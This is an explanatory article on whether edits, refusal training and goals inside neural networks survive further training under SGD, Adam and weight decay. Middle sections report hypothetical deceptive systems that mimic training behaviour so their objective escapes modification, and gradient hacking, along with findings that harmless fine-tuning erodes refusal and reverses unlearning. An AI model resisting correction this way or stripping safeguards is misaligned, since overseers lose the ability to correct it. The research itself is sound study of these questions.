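# Unrewarded versus penalized internal changes in neural network training

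## Why it matters whether training opposes a change or ignores it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, most of which reduce the network's error on a set of examples. An internal change is a difference in the weights that may or may not survive further training. It may come from direct editing or earlier training. The change is penalized if it raises the error on the examples now in use, because training then opposes it. It is unrewarded if it has no effect on that error, in which case training neither favours nor opposes it.

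The distinction matters to anyone who alters a trained network and then trains it further or gives it to someone who will. Language models normally go through several stages of training before release, and customers often train them again afterward.

### A single training step

The loss is one number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. *Neural Networks I*, a set of Boston University course notes, works through an example network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit computes w₁x + b₁ and passes on the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The output multiplies that value by w₂ and adds b₂. All four adjustable numbers count as weights here, and they start at w₁ = 1, b₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −2 and b₂ = 1. The only training example is x = 1, for which the correct output is 0. The network outputs −2, so the loss (half the squared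 error) is 2.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each measuring how much the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Here the slopes are 4 for w₁, 4 for b₁, −3 for w₂ and −2 for b₂. Each weight then moves in the direction opposite its slope, by the slope times the learning rate η. With η = 0.05, w₁ goes from 1 to 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.8, and b₁, w₂ and b₂ become 0.3, −1.85 and 1.1. The output is now −0.935, and the loss has fallen from 2 to 0.437. Training a real network repeats this many thousands of times with millions or billions of weights.

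Real training sets are too big to go through at every step, so each step uses a small random sample called a batch. The course notes give 32 to 256 examples as typical. The slopes from a batch are only estimates of the slopes on the full data, and they vary randomly from one step to the next. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

The same toy network shows both kinds of change. Suppose someone edits w₁ from 1 to 1.2 just before the step. On the example x = 1, the loss rises from 2 to 2.88 and the slope for w₁ steepens to 4.8, so the step lowers w₁ to 0.96. Without the edit, the step would have taken w₁ to 0.8. One step therefore shrinks the difference in w₁ between the edited and unedited networks from 0.2 to 0.16, which makes the edit a penalized change on this data.

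If the example is instead x = −1, the hidden unit's sum is −0.5 without the edit and −0.7 with it, so the unit outputs zero either way. The network's output doesn't change, the loss stays at 0.5, and the slope for w₁ is exactly zero. The edited weight stays at 1.2 as long as the data look like this. (If every training example switches the unit off, its w₁ and b₁ never change again, and practitioners call the unit "dead".) Whether the edit is penalized or unrewarded therefore depends on the data, and can't be determined from the weights alone.

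Language models are mostly trained with Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014), a refinement of SGD. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. The step is the learning rate η times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. Multiplying all the gradients by 100 leaves the step unchanged, and no step is much larger than η. A shallow slope that points the same way in batch after batch therefore moves a weight about as fast as a steep one, while a slope that keeps changing sign mostly averages out.

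Weight decay is a separate rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction, ηλ, at each step, regardless of the data. *Neural Networks I* leaves it out of the worked step above, but most language-model training includes it, usually through AdamW, the version of Adam that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proposed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as the typical value for language models. With η = 0.001, Kingma and Ba's suggested default, each step would remove one ten-thousandth of every weight.

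Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. It uses the same training method, but the new data may not support a change that the old data supported.

### Three internal changes

The most literal case is a fact that someone writes into a language model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this called ROME, which in one example makes a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. ROME treats one of the model's middle layers as a lookup table, in which a pattern of activity representing a subject (the key) retrieves a pattern representing what the model has stored about it (the value). It first runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the activity to get the key. It then searches for a value that makes the model complete a sentence about the Space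 Needle's location with "Paris". Finally, it adjusts one matrix of weights so that the key retrieves the new value, while disturbing the other entries in the table as little as possible. On a standard test with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, 99.8% of such edits succeeded.

A habit of refusing harmful requests is also an internal change. Developers produce it by fine-tuning the model on harmful queries paired with refusals, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes, rather than by editing the weights by hand. The change is everything this fine-tuning did to the weights, which is much harder to locate than one altered matrix.

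The third case is an edited goal, and it is still largely a thought experiment. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in its training mazes happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. Suppose an engineer found the weights that encode the agent's goal and swapped the one for the other. As long as the doors stay red the agent does just as well as before, and training has nothing to correct. Had the engineer put in "reach something blue", the agent would start to miss the doors and training would push back. (Whether agents hold their goals in such a tidy, editable form is disputed.)

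### Will it still be there?

In all three cases, someone alters a network's internals, training continues, and somebody needs to know whether the alteration will survive. They may want it to survive or to disappear. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) points out that an operator who has corrected a fact wants to fine-tune without having to correct it again, whereas an operator who has unknowingly downloaded a model with a malicious edit is better off if fine-tuning removes it.

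One of the two simple answers people tend to start from is that a change the loss ignores gets no gradient and so does not happen. Hubinger and colleagues reason this way about a hypothetical system that has its own objective but behaves during training exactly as its trainers intend, in order to avoid being modified. Because its real objective then has almost no effect on its outputs, training puts little pressure on that objective, which becomes "effectively locked in". They allow exceptions for random drift and for any implicit penalties on complexity or running time, but do not estimate how large these effects are. The reasoning is correct in the toy network with x = −1, where the slope for w₁ is zero and w₁ does not move.

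If the loss opposes a change, the gradient will reverse it. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues this at length for the case of a gradient hacker, a hypothetical part of a network that would steer training to protect itself. According to the post, each training step computes a slope for every weight at once, so if a circuit makes the outputs worse, training simultaneously weakens the circuit, scrambles the inputs it relies on, cuts down its connections to the rest of the network and makes the parts downstream less sensitive to it. The post concludes that nothing with a differentiable path to the loss can shield itself from these updates.

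I̶n̶ ̶p̶r̶a̶c̶t̶i̶c̶e̶ there are gaps.

The post lists several exceptions, including regions where the loss is so flat that a harmful circuit could last for an entire training run. It also limits its claim to supervised learning on fixed data, and bases it on reasoning and on failed attempts to build a toy gradient hacker by hand. The post is right that training tends to reverse an ordinary penalized change, which has no means of resisting correction, but it doesn't say how long this takes. A correction that needs ten million steps would have almost no effect in a fine-tuning run of a thousand.

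"No gradient, so no change" has a bigger hole in it, because a slope in the loss is not the only thing that moves weights. Three other forces can wear away an unrewarded change:

- weight decay
- random drift, the undirected wandering that comes from the random choice of examples in each batch
- interference, damage from updates that serve some other purpose but pass through the same weights or activations

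Fine-tuning can erase an internal change even when the training data have nothing to do with it. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited false facts into GPT-2 XL, such as that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5, and then fine-tuned the model on data from which they had removed everything relevant to the edits. Many of the edits disappeared anyway. Facts from the model's original training held up much better. Editing had already cut the share of these facts that the model got right from 100% to around 80%, but fine-tuning left that share about the same. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about either set of facts, so absence from the data cannot determine whether a fact survives.

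Cheng and colleagues found the same general pattern across 254 combinations of model, editing method and fine-tuning method. In one of the worst cases, the success rate of 1,000 edits to Llama 2 fell from 93% to 50%. The effect is uneven: in one setting with GPT-2 XL, the success rate rose by about three percentage points after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

Refusal can disappear even faster. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples, none of which contained a refusal. In the worst case, the models then complied with 85.7% of harmful requests. Refusal collapsed to a comparable degree with random examples and with examples with low gradient conflict, which suggests that the collapse did not depend on a few examples whose gradients happened to point against refusal.

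*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar weakening of refusal after training on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 2% of the time before this training and between 20% and 60% of the time after it, depending on the model. When the training mix also included 3,000 of the original safety examples, on which refusing lowers the loss, the rate was again about 2%. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) calls this kind of erosion under later, harmless training "wash-out".

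None of these experiments proves that an unrewarded change eroded. Training data may oppose a change even if they never mention it. For example, a few hundred examples of cheerful compliance could well push a model slightly away from refusing anything. To find out what happened in such a case, researchers have to measure the slope of the loss along the change, then work out how much of the change each of the other forces could have removed.

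### Counting weight decay separately

Whether a change counts as unrewarded depends on what the objective includes, and weight decay is a hard case. Under plain SGD, shrinking every weight by the fraction ηλ at each step has exactly the same effect as adding an L2 penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. Weight decay could therefore be counted as part of the objective, but then almost no change would be strictly neutral, because a neutral change would have to leave the sum of squares exactly the same. In the toy network with x = −1, raising w₁ from 1 to 1.2 would be penalized because it increases that sum, and lowering w₁ to 0.8 would be rewarded.

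Here, "training loss" means only the error on the training data, without weight decay. A change that does not affect this error is unrewarded, even while weight decay is shrinking it.

There is also a technical reason to prefer this. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that weight decay and an L2 penalty in the loss are not equivalent for optimizers like Adam, which rescale different weights' updates by different amounts. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) restates the point. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales its gradient along with the rest of the loss gradient. AdamW instead applies the shrinkage separately, without that rescaling.

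For an unrewarded change, the difference between putting an L2 penalty in Adam's loss and using AdamW can be large. Take a weight of 1.2 that gets no gradient from the data, with a learning rate η of 0.001 and a decay coefficient λ of 0.1. With the penalty in the loss, Adam's running averages contain only the penalty's gradient, and Adam rescales it into a step of about 0.001, however small λ is. AdamW subtracts ηλ times the weight, or 0.00012, so the weight at first shrinks about eight times more slowly. Under AdamW, the shrinkage depends only on η, λ and the number of steps, so an engineer can calculate it before the run. Loshchilov and Hutter complained that common software libraries also called the L2 version "weight decay", so it helps to check which version a training run uses.

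## Telling which kind of change you have

The loss can be flat in the direction of a change for four reasons. It may be that no training example uses the altered part (a silent change), that the examples' gradients cancel out (a balanced change), that other weights compensate (a redundant change), or that the loss is flat only at the starting point. Weight decay affects all four kinds of change, but the other forces affect only some.

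The edit to w₁ in the toy network was silent when the only example was x = −1, because the hidden unit was off. Some edits are also silent in a network that reads handwritten digits from images in which one corner pixel is always black, with value zero. The weights leading out of that pixel always multiply zero, so they could be set to anything without affecting the output. Their slope is exactly zero on every example, so the random choice of examples can't make them drift. Interference can reach a switched-off unit deep inside a network, since training may alter the earlier layers and switch the unit on, but it can't reach the corner pixel's weights because training doesn't change the images.

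For a balanced change, suppose a network has a single weight b and outputs b whatever the input. It has two training examples, with correct answers 1 and −1, and the loss is the average absolute error. That loss is 1 for every b between −1 and 1, so moving b from 0 to 0.2 costs nothing. But one example always pulls b up and the other pulls it down equally hard. Any batch that happens to contain more of one than the other moves b, so a balanced change drifts. The balance also lasts only as long as the mix of examples stays the same. (With half the squared error as the loss, the pulls cancel only at b = 0. Moving b to 0.2 raises the average loss from 0.5 to 0.52, which makes the change a penalized one.)

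Doubling w₁ and b₁, to 2 and 1, and halving w₂, to −1, is a redundant change in the toy network. On x = 1 the hidden unit now produces 3 instead of 1.5, but the halved output weight cancels the doubling, so the output is still −2. The output is also unchanged for every other input. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes other such changes, such as duplicating a hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Redundant changes can alter hidden activity a great deal. The researchers altered a digit classifier until its hidden activity on 1,024 images, plotted together, looked like a picture of two elephants, and the network still gave every training image the same label as before.

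A redundant change can still affect what training does next. One SGD step with η = 0.05 takes the original toy network's output from −2 to −0.935 and the rescaled network's from −2 to −0.86. If later training moves w₂ for another reason, the compensation no longer fits, and the loss gradient may start to change w₁ and b₁. Weight decay also matters because it favours small weights. Braun and colleagues proved that in two-layer linear networks, the smallest weights that reach the lowest loss split the work equally between the layers and leave out every unused part. Decay therefore tends to reduce lopsided splits and unused parts.

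A change can be flat only at the start. For example, if the toy network gains a second hidden unit with an incoming weight of 1, no bias and an outgoing weight of 0, its output stays the same. The loss has no slope in the incoming weight, because that weight's effect on the output is multiplied by the outgoing weight of 0, but it has a slope of −2 in the outgoing weight. One training step raises the outgoing weight to 0.1, which gives the loss a slope of about −0.08 in the incoming weight. Curvature links the two weights, so moving one creates a slope in the other. From then on every force can affect the change, including the loss itself, which may reinforce or counteract it.

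Braun and colleagues added random noise to the weights of networks with such changes. Changes along unused input directions, like those to the corner pixel's weights, made no difference. Digit classifiers with rescaled units or units with zero outgoing weights lost accuracy faster than the originals. Those with duplicated units held up better, because noise in the two copies partly averages out. The experiment measured how fragile the outputs were rather than how long a change lasts, but it shows that changes with identical loss can behave differently once the weights move.

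### Reading the loss and its slopes

The easiest check is to compute the loss with and without the change on the same examples, taken from the data that the next round of training will use. If the loss is clearly higher with the change, the change is penalized on that data.

If the two losses match, the result is harder to interpret. The check measures the loss only at the two end points, so it can't detect a slope that will appear later or show how the loss varies between those points. In the toy example, the original and rescaled networks both have a loss of 2, but the loss is 2.82 halfway along the straight line between them.

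The slopes on single examples help explain why the loss didn't change. For each example, we can multiply each altered weight's slope by its change and add up the products. In the silent case, every slope is zero. In the balanced case, some examples have positive totals and others have negative ones. In the redundant case, the products cancel within each example, at least for a small change. If the toy network's w₁ and b₁ grow by 1% and w₂ shrinks by 1%, the total on x = 1 is 4 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.005 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.

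*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) defines coherence, a single number that measures how much examples' gradients agree. It is the average dot product between different examples' gradients, divided by the average squared length of those gradients. Coherence is 1 when all the gradients are identical and 0 when they average to zero. If every gradient is zero, it is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Coherence can therefore distinguish a balanced change, which scores 0, from a silent one, which has no score, even though the average gradient is zero for both.

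Adding up slopes can hide large effects that cancel out. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient on questions a language model already answered correctly with the gradient on questions it was about to learn. They multiplied the two slopes for each weight and summed the products, so a negative total means that the new learning damages the old answers. For Qwen2.5 3B on a set of science questions, weights where the two gradients agreed contributed +2,237 and weights where they conflicted contributed −2,569. The total was only −332, about 7% of the combined size of the two parts.

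Even so, the total was usually informative. In the same case, the researchers ranked the known questions with negative totals from most to least negative. The model forgot 56.4% of the most negative third and 2.0% of the least negative third. But with Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions, the figures were 12.6% and 11.1%, so the ranking hardly predicted forgetting. Yang and colleagues note that their analysis considers only the slope at the current weights. So it would miss a change that is flat only at the start.

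### Why a tiny slope can matter

The bigger problem with both checks is that they measure the slope of the loss, but Adam's steps aren't proportional to that slope. A slope of one millionth would barely move a weight under SGD, but if the slope is the same in every batch, Adam moves the weight by almost the full learning rate at each step.

Adam's average step for a weight depends on how consistent the weight's slope is. If the slope has average μ and random spread σ, the average step is roughly η × μ/√(μ² + σ²), where η is the learning rate (Xu, 2026, *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*). A slope whose average is a tenth of its spread therefore moves the weight by about η/10 per step on average.

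The size of a slope matters only when it is extremely small. To avoid dividing by zero, Adam adds a small constant to the denominator, which Kingma and Ba set at 10⁻⁸ by default. Even a perfectly steady slope of 10⁻¹¹ would move a weight by about a thousandth of η per step, so a change is silent only if its slopes are exactly zero. Such slopes are less common in many language models, because their units are smoother than the toy network's and rarely switch off completely.

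*Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Adam enlarges gradients while training a language model with 130 million weights. At a learning rate of 0.003, Adam multiplied gradients by roughly 100 to 10,000 on average for most of the run. SGD multiplies gradients only by its learning rate, which peaked at 0.5 because training diverged at higher values. Adam's steps were therefore more than 100 times larger, so a slope too shallow to matter under SGD could reverse a change under Adam.

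This applies to most large language models. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 highest-scoring models on one index of model ability, and every pretraining optimizer their developers disclosed was a variant of Adam or of a newer method, Muon. Muon works on whole weight matrices. As *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) explains, it keeps the directions in a gradient matrix but discards their strengths, so it too enlarges small consistent gradients.

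Adam can push along a direction in which the loss has no slope. In the 1% rescaling of the toy network, the slopes summed to zero. Adam's first step depends only on the signs of the slopes, so it moves w₁ and b₁ down by η and w₂ up by η. The same sum for this step is η × (−0.01 − 0.005 + 0.02), or 0.005η, so part of the step carries the network further along the rescaling.

The same thing happens in language models. Their layers pass information through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. An engineer can rotate this list without changing the model's outputs, as long as every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) confirmed that random rotations barely affected the loss of a model with 200 million weights. No position should therefore be special, yet in a typical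 layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 positions sometimes held extreme values. The researchers ruled out two other explanations and suspected that Adam was the cause.

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus then trained the same 12-million-weight model with each optimizer. They measured excess kurtosis, which is about zero when no position stands out. It rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. A reader of their post asked what would happen if someone trained with Adam and then switched to SGD. The guess in reply was that the special positions would persist, because SGD doesn't push against them. That would make them a good example of an unrewarded change, but the post doesn't include the experiment.

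### Measuring the optimizer's actual push

Since Adam's steps can differ so much from the gradient, the most direct check is to record the steps themselves. At each step, take the optimizer's update to the altered weights, before weight decay, and call it u. Let r be the direction that leads from the changed weights back to the original ones. The opposing alignment is

c = the average of (u · r) / (|u| |r|) over many steps.

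Each term is a cosine, which is 1 if the update points exactly in the direction that undoes the change, 0 if it is at right angles to that direction, and negative if it reinforces the change. The calculation should exclude updates to the rest of the network, because they would lengthen u without affecting the change.

A single update is weak evidence. Xu trained a model with 51 million weights and found the direction in which they moved over the whole run. The gradient from a single batch had a cosine similarity of only about ±0.01 with that direction, but for the combined movement over 200 steps early in training, the similarity was 0.20 to 0.34. Over those steps, a push too weak to see in one batch had added up, while most of the random movement had cancelled out.

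However, those higher figures aren't values of c. Adding up updates before taking the cosine reduces noise and makes the result larger. If single updates have an average cosine of 0.01 and their random parts are independent, the sum of 200 of them has a cosine of about 0.14. Xu's sums also include weight decay, set high at 0.5. The direction came from the same run that the updates had shaped, which also favours alignment. This last problem doesn't arise with a deliberate edit, because r is known before training starts.

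Training may also move the weights toward their old values for reasons unrelated to the change. In the toy network with x = 1, one step lowered the edited w₁ by 0.24, but it also lowered the unedited w₁ by 0.20, so only the extra 0.04 undid part of the edit. To correct for this, one can train an unedited copy on the same batches and subtract its alignment from that of the edited network.

The value of c can also change during a run. In Xu's experiment, the alignment changed sign around step 5,000, some time after the training objective began giving double weight to a side task. A measurement from the first few hundred steps would have given the wrong direction for the second half.

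### A running example

The following example puts numbers on these forces. It is an illustration with round figures, not a measurement of any model.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of altered weights | 10,000 |
| Change in each weight (δ) | 0.01 |
| Total length of the change | √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0 |
| Learning rate (η) | 0.0003 |
| Weight decay (λ) | 0.1 |
| Further training | 10,000 steps |
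| Movement of each weight per step | about η |

The settings are realistic. For instance, *AdamS* (2025) describes pretraining a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model with AdamW, a peak learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1.

If each of the 10,000 weights moves by η, the whole update has length √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03. On average, 0.03c of that length goes toward undoing the change. The change is 1.0 long, so undoing it takes 1.0/(0.03c) steps, or about 33/c. The number of weights lengthens the update and the change by the same factor and cancels out, which leaves a general formula:

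steps to undo the change ≈ δ/(ηc).

With c = 0.01, a sustained push would undo the change in about 3,300 steps, a third of the way through the run.

Weight decay removes a fraction ηλ of the change at each step. For each weight this is ηλδ, or 0.0000003 at the start, while the push from the loss removes ηc. The two are equal when

c = λδ = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

This break-even point doesn't depend on the learning rate, which cancels, but it rises with the size of the change. If δ were 0.1, weight decay would remove ten times as much per step, and the push would need an alignment of 0.01 to match it.

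A common simplification is that each weight moves by about η. *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) treats the typical AdamW step as a constant times η and sets the constant to 1. Measured steps tend to be smaller. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that their typical size was usually 0.2 to 0.4 times η. Xu's analysis of momentum, Adam's running average of the gradient, helps explain why. If a weight's gradient is pure noise, averaging leaves a step of about 0.23η.

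The measured step size should therefore replace η wherever the formulas describe the push from the loss. The weight decay term stays the same, since AdamW doesn't rescale it. With steps of 0.2η to 0.4η, a push with a given c takes 2.5 to 5 times as long to undo the change, and the break-even alignment rises to between 0.0025 and 0.005.

A push as weak as c = 0.001 is hard to detect in a single update because chance can produce a larger cosine. For random directions among D weights, Xu gives the expected size of the cosine as √(2/(πD)), which is 0.008 for 10,000 weights. Positive and negative cosines cancel in a long average, so about 400 independent updates would reduce the random error to about 0.0005, half the size of the push. But real updates are less random than this formula assumes. In Xu's model, the cosines were about 0.01, while chance alone would have produced about 0.00045. It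 is therefore safer to estimate the error from the spread of the measured cosines, and to repeat the measurement for some random directions of the same size.

Comparing losses can miss a change that the loss opposes as strongly as weight decay does. The multipliers that Glentis and colleagues measured imply typical slopes of between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ per weight. At c = 0.001, the consistent part of each slope is about a thousandth of that. If 10,000 weights each change by 0.01, the consistent part changes the loss by between 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ in total. Language-model losses are often around 3, and near that value ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent differences below about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

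"Unrewarded" and "penalized" are therefore the ends of a scale. A change with c = 0.0001 is technically penalized, but in the running example weight decay initially removes ten times as much of it as the loss does, so it will behave much like an unrewarded change. At c = 0.1, the loss pushes a hundred times harder than weight decay, so weight decay hardly matters.

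## How fast training reverses a change it opposes

When the loss directly opposes a change, a short formula gives the time training takes to reverse it. This time is a useful baseline for comparison with the slower forces.

Suppose the loss has its minimum at the unchanged weights and curves upward around them like a bowl. If δ is the size of the change and h is the curvature, the extra loss is ½hδ² and its slope is hδ. One step of plain gradient descent subtracts η times the slope, which leaves (1 − ηh)δ. After t steps, what remains is

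δₜ = (1 − ηh)ᵗ δ₀.

Each training step removes the same fraction of the remaining difference. For the toy network's w₁ on x = 1, the curvature was 4 and η was 0.05, so one step removed a fifth of the difference, reducing it from 0.2 to 0.16.

For small ηh, the half-life is about 0.69/(ηh) steps. With η = 0.01, that is 69 steps if the curvature is 1 and about 69,000 if it is 0.001. (If ηh is above 2, each step overshoots by more than it corrects, and training diverges.)

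Most changes have components in several directions with different curvatures. If a change has equal components in two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.001, then after 1,000 steps at η = 0.01 the first component has almost vanished and the second has shrunk by 1%. The extra loss has fallen by 99.9%, but 70% of the change's length is still in the weights, so a loss that is back to normal is poor evidence that the change is gone.

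Adam removes a roughly constant amount of the change per step, whereas SGD removes a roughly constant fraction. Reversing the change with Adam therefore takes about δ/(ηc) steps, where c is the opposing alignment. In the running example, that is about 33 steps if every update points straight back and about 3,300 if c is 0.01. This formula doesn't include curvature, so making the whole loss a thousand times flatter would leave Adam's speed about the same, but it would slow SGD a thousandfold.

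The figure of 3,300 steps assumes that c stays constant, which is optimistic. As a change shrinks, the slope opposing it shrinks too, while the random variation between batches may not. If c starts at 0.01 and falls in proportion to the remaining change, 3,300 steps remove 63% of the change and 10,000 steps remove 95%. So the formula gives a better estimate of when a reversal will be well under way than of when it will be complete.

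Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tested how reversal depends on the learning rate, η. They trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that omitted half of the grammar's rules, so using those rules now raised the loss. The omitted rules' share of the model's output fell from about a half to nearly zero. The researchers repeated this at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003, and the curves of this share coincided once they multiplied the number of steps by η. Reversal was ten times as fast at ten times the learning rate, as the Adam formula predicts.

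Rules at higher levels of the grammar took longer to disappear, because single words carry less information about them and the gradient against them is weaker. The times fitted a pattern in which rules at the top of the four levels take about five times as long to disappear as rules at the bottom. Luo and colleagues derived this pattern from the size of the first gradient step, but note that the derivation is justified only for the bottom level.

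### Removing a concept and training it back

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran an early experiment on this question in language models, reported in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They trained DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently each one responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and resumed training on the same task.

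The F1 score, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the pruning. It recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight. Two passes are roughly 3,700 steps, estimated from the batch size and the number of sentences. Most of the recovery happened before the first measurement, at two passes, so its half-life may have been much shorter than 3,700 steps.

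The concept seemed to come back in different layers. Before pruning, 22% of the neurons in layer 6 were strongly associated with place names, the highest share of any layer. After retraining, layer 6's share was down to 9%, and layer 4 had the highest, at 20%. In GPT-2, the concept spread about evenly across the layers. Lo and colleagues suggest that some neurons were primed to take over because they already responded to something similar. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes it responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight it responded to a mixture of old and new words.

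The evidence that the model recovered is more convincing than the account of where the concept went. Association is measured by a neuron's rank within the model, so deleting the top half moves other neurons up the list even if those neurons haven't changed. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, pruning the supposed place-name neurons lowered the F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, but pruning the same number of neurons at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. It is therefore doubtful that the method found the neurons the task most depended on in that model.

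In another experiment, reported in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", which should end in "Rebecca". Earlier research had traced the ability to complete such sentences to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The researchers first trained the model on sentences that ended in "Mark" instead. In five epochs, the right name's score minus the wrong name's score fell from an average of 3.55 to −11.06. When they retrained the model on correct sentences, the original heads returned to their old roles, often more strongly than before. A second task, comparing numbers, gave a similar result.

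The difference probably comes from how much of the original component remained. Bad training data had altered the heads in GPT-2 small without removing them, so training could restore them quickly. Lo and colleagues had zeroed whole neurons, and the remaining neurons could take over the function sooner than the zeroed ones could recover.

Training can restore a network's behaviour without fully restoring its weights, even when every part of the network survives. With b₂ set to 3, the toy network gives the correct output of zero for x = 1. Raising w₁ from 1 to 1.2 changes the output to −0.4. Gradient descent with η = 0.05 brings the output back to almost zero within a few steps, but much of the correction comes from changes to b₁, w₂ and b₂. As a result, w₁ settles at about 1.13, which leaves about two thirds of the edit in place. The remaining difference no longer affects the loss on this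 example, so the penalized change has become an unrewarded one.

A function can even return without training. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes earlier work on sentences like those about Mark and Rebecca. When researchers switched off the heads that supply the name, a backup head took over and heads that had been suppressing the name had less effect. To avoid crediting training with this compensation, anyone timing a recovery should measure performance after the damage but before the first training step.

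Recovery also requires that the weights still being trained can compensate for the change. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) reports a test in which researchers disabled one module of a recurrent network and retrained only the output layer. Performance partly recovered on a memory task, but it stayed close to chance at most difficulty levels of a parity task, which requires determining whether a count is odd or even.

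### Relearning after unlearning

Machine unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Later training on data containing that knowledge opposes this change, so relearning experiments measure how fast training reverses a change it opposes.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used questions and answers about invented authors. They made Llama 3.2 models forget some of these authors, then trained the models for one more pass on the retained data, the forgotten data or both. The table gives results for the 3-billion-weight model, averaged over forgotten sets of different sizes. The scores are extraction strengths, which are high when the model can complete an answer from its first few words.

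| Model | After unlearning | Retained data | Forgotten data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forgotten data | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| RMU (alters one layer's hidden activity) | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| NPO (trains against the answers) | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| FRP (zeroes selected weights) | 0.093 | 0.127 | 0.132 | 0.195 |

One pass of further training over both sets undoes most of RMU's effect, although RMU looks like the best of the three methods before that training. A pass over the forgotten data alone undoes much less, probably because there is so little of it that the pass takes few steps.

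FRP, the method Chen and colleagues proposed, zeroes weights that matter more for the forgotten data than for the retained data. Training on the retained data barely moves those weights if their inputs stay inactive, as with the corner pixel in the digit classifier. Training on the forgotten data reactivates those inputs, which weakens the protection. FRP also damaged the model's general usefulness more than RMU or NPO did.

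Training only on retained data, without any of the unlearned examples, can sometimes reverse unlearning almost completely. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that this raised image classifiers' accuracy on the unlearned examples from about 50% to nearly 100%. The distance between the original and unlearned weights helped predict how well a model resisted this reversal, as did whether the loss stayed low along the straight line between them.

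Chen and colleagues dispute that distance is enough to predict recovery. Across 30 unlearned language models, distance had a rank correlation of −0.36 with later recovery, compared with −0.78 for a score that measures whether the edit changed weights important for the forgotten data and spared those important for the retained data. This fits the formula δ/(ηc), because distance gives only the numerator, and training can still push strongly and consistently against a large edit.

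The topic of the new data does not reliably predict how strong that push will be. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on sentences about different entities in the same format brought back forgotten facts, while fine-tuning on sentences about the same entities in a different format did not. Screening the data only by topic would have let through the set that restored the facts.

How researchers remove the knowledge also affects how quickly it returns. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares activity layer by layer and finds that unlearning left roughly the first two thirds of the layers almost unchanged, so later training only has to correct the last few. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), models retrained on a tenth of the forgotten data recovered less if they had unlearned through updates to whole weight matrices than if they had unlearned with AdamW. With the unlearning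 method RMU, the matrix updates also pushed internal activity further from its original state, which may be why they took more training to undo.

In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), relearning improved accuracy in every case but never restored it to the original level. The remaining gap was wider after researchers removed 30–50% of the knowledge than after they removed 10%.

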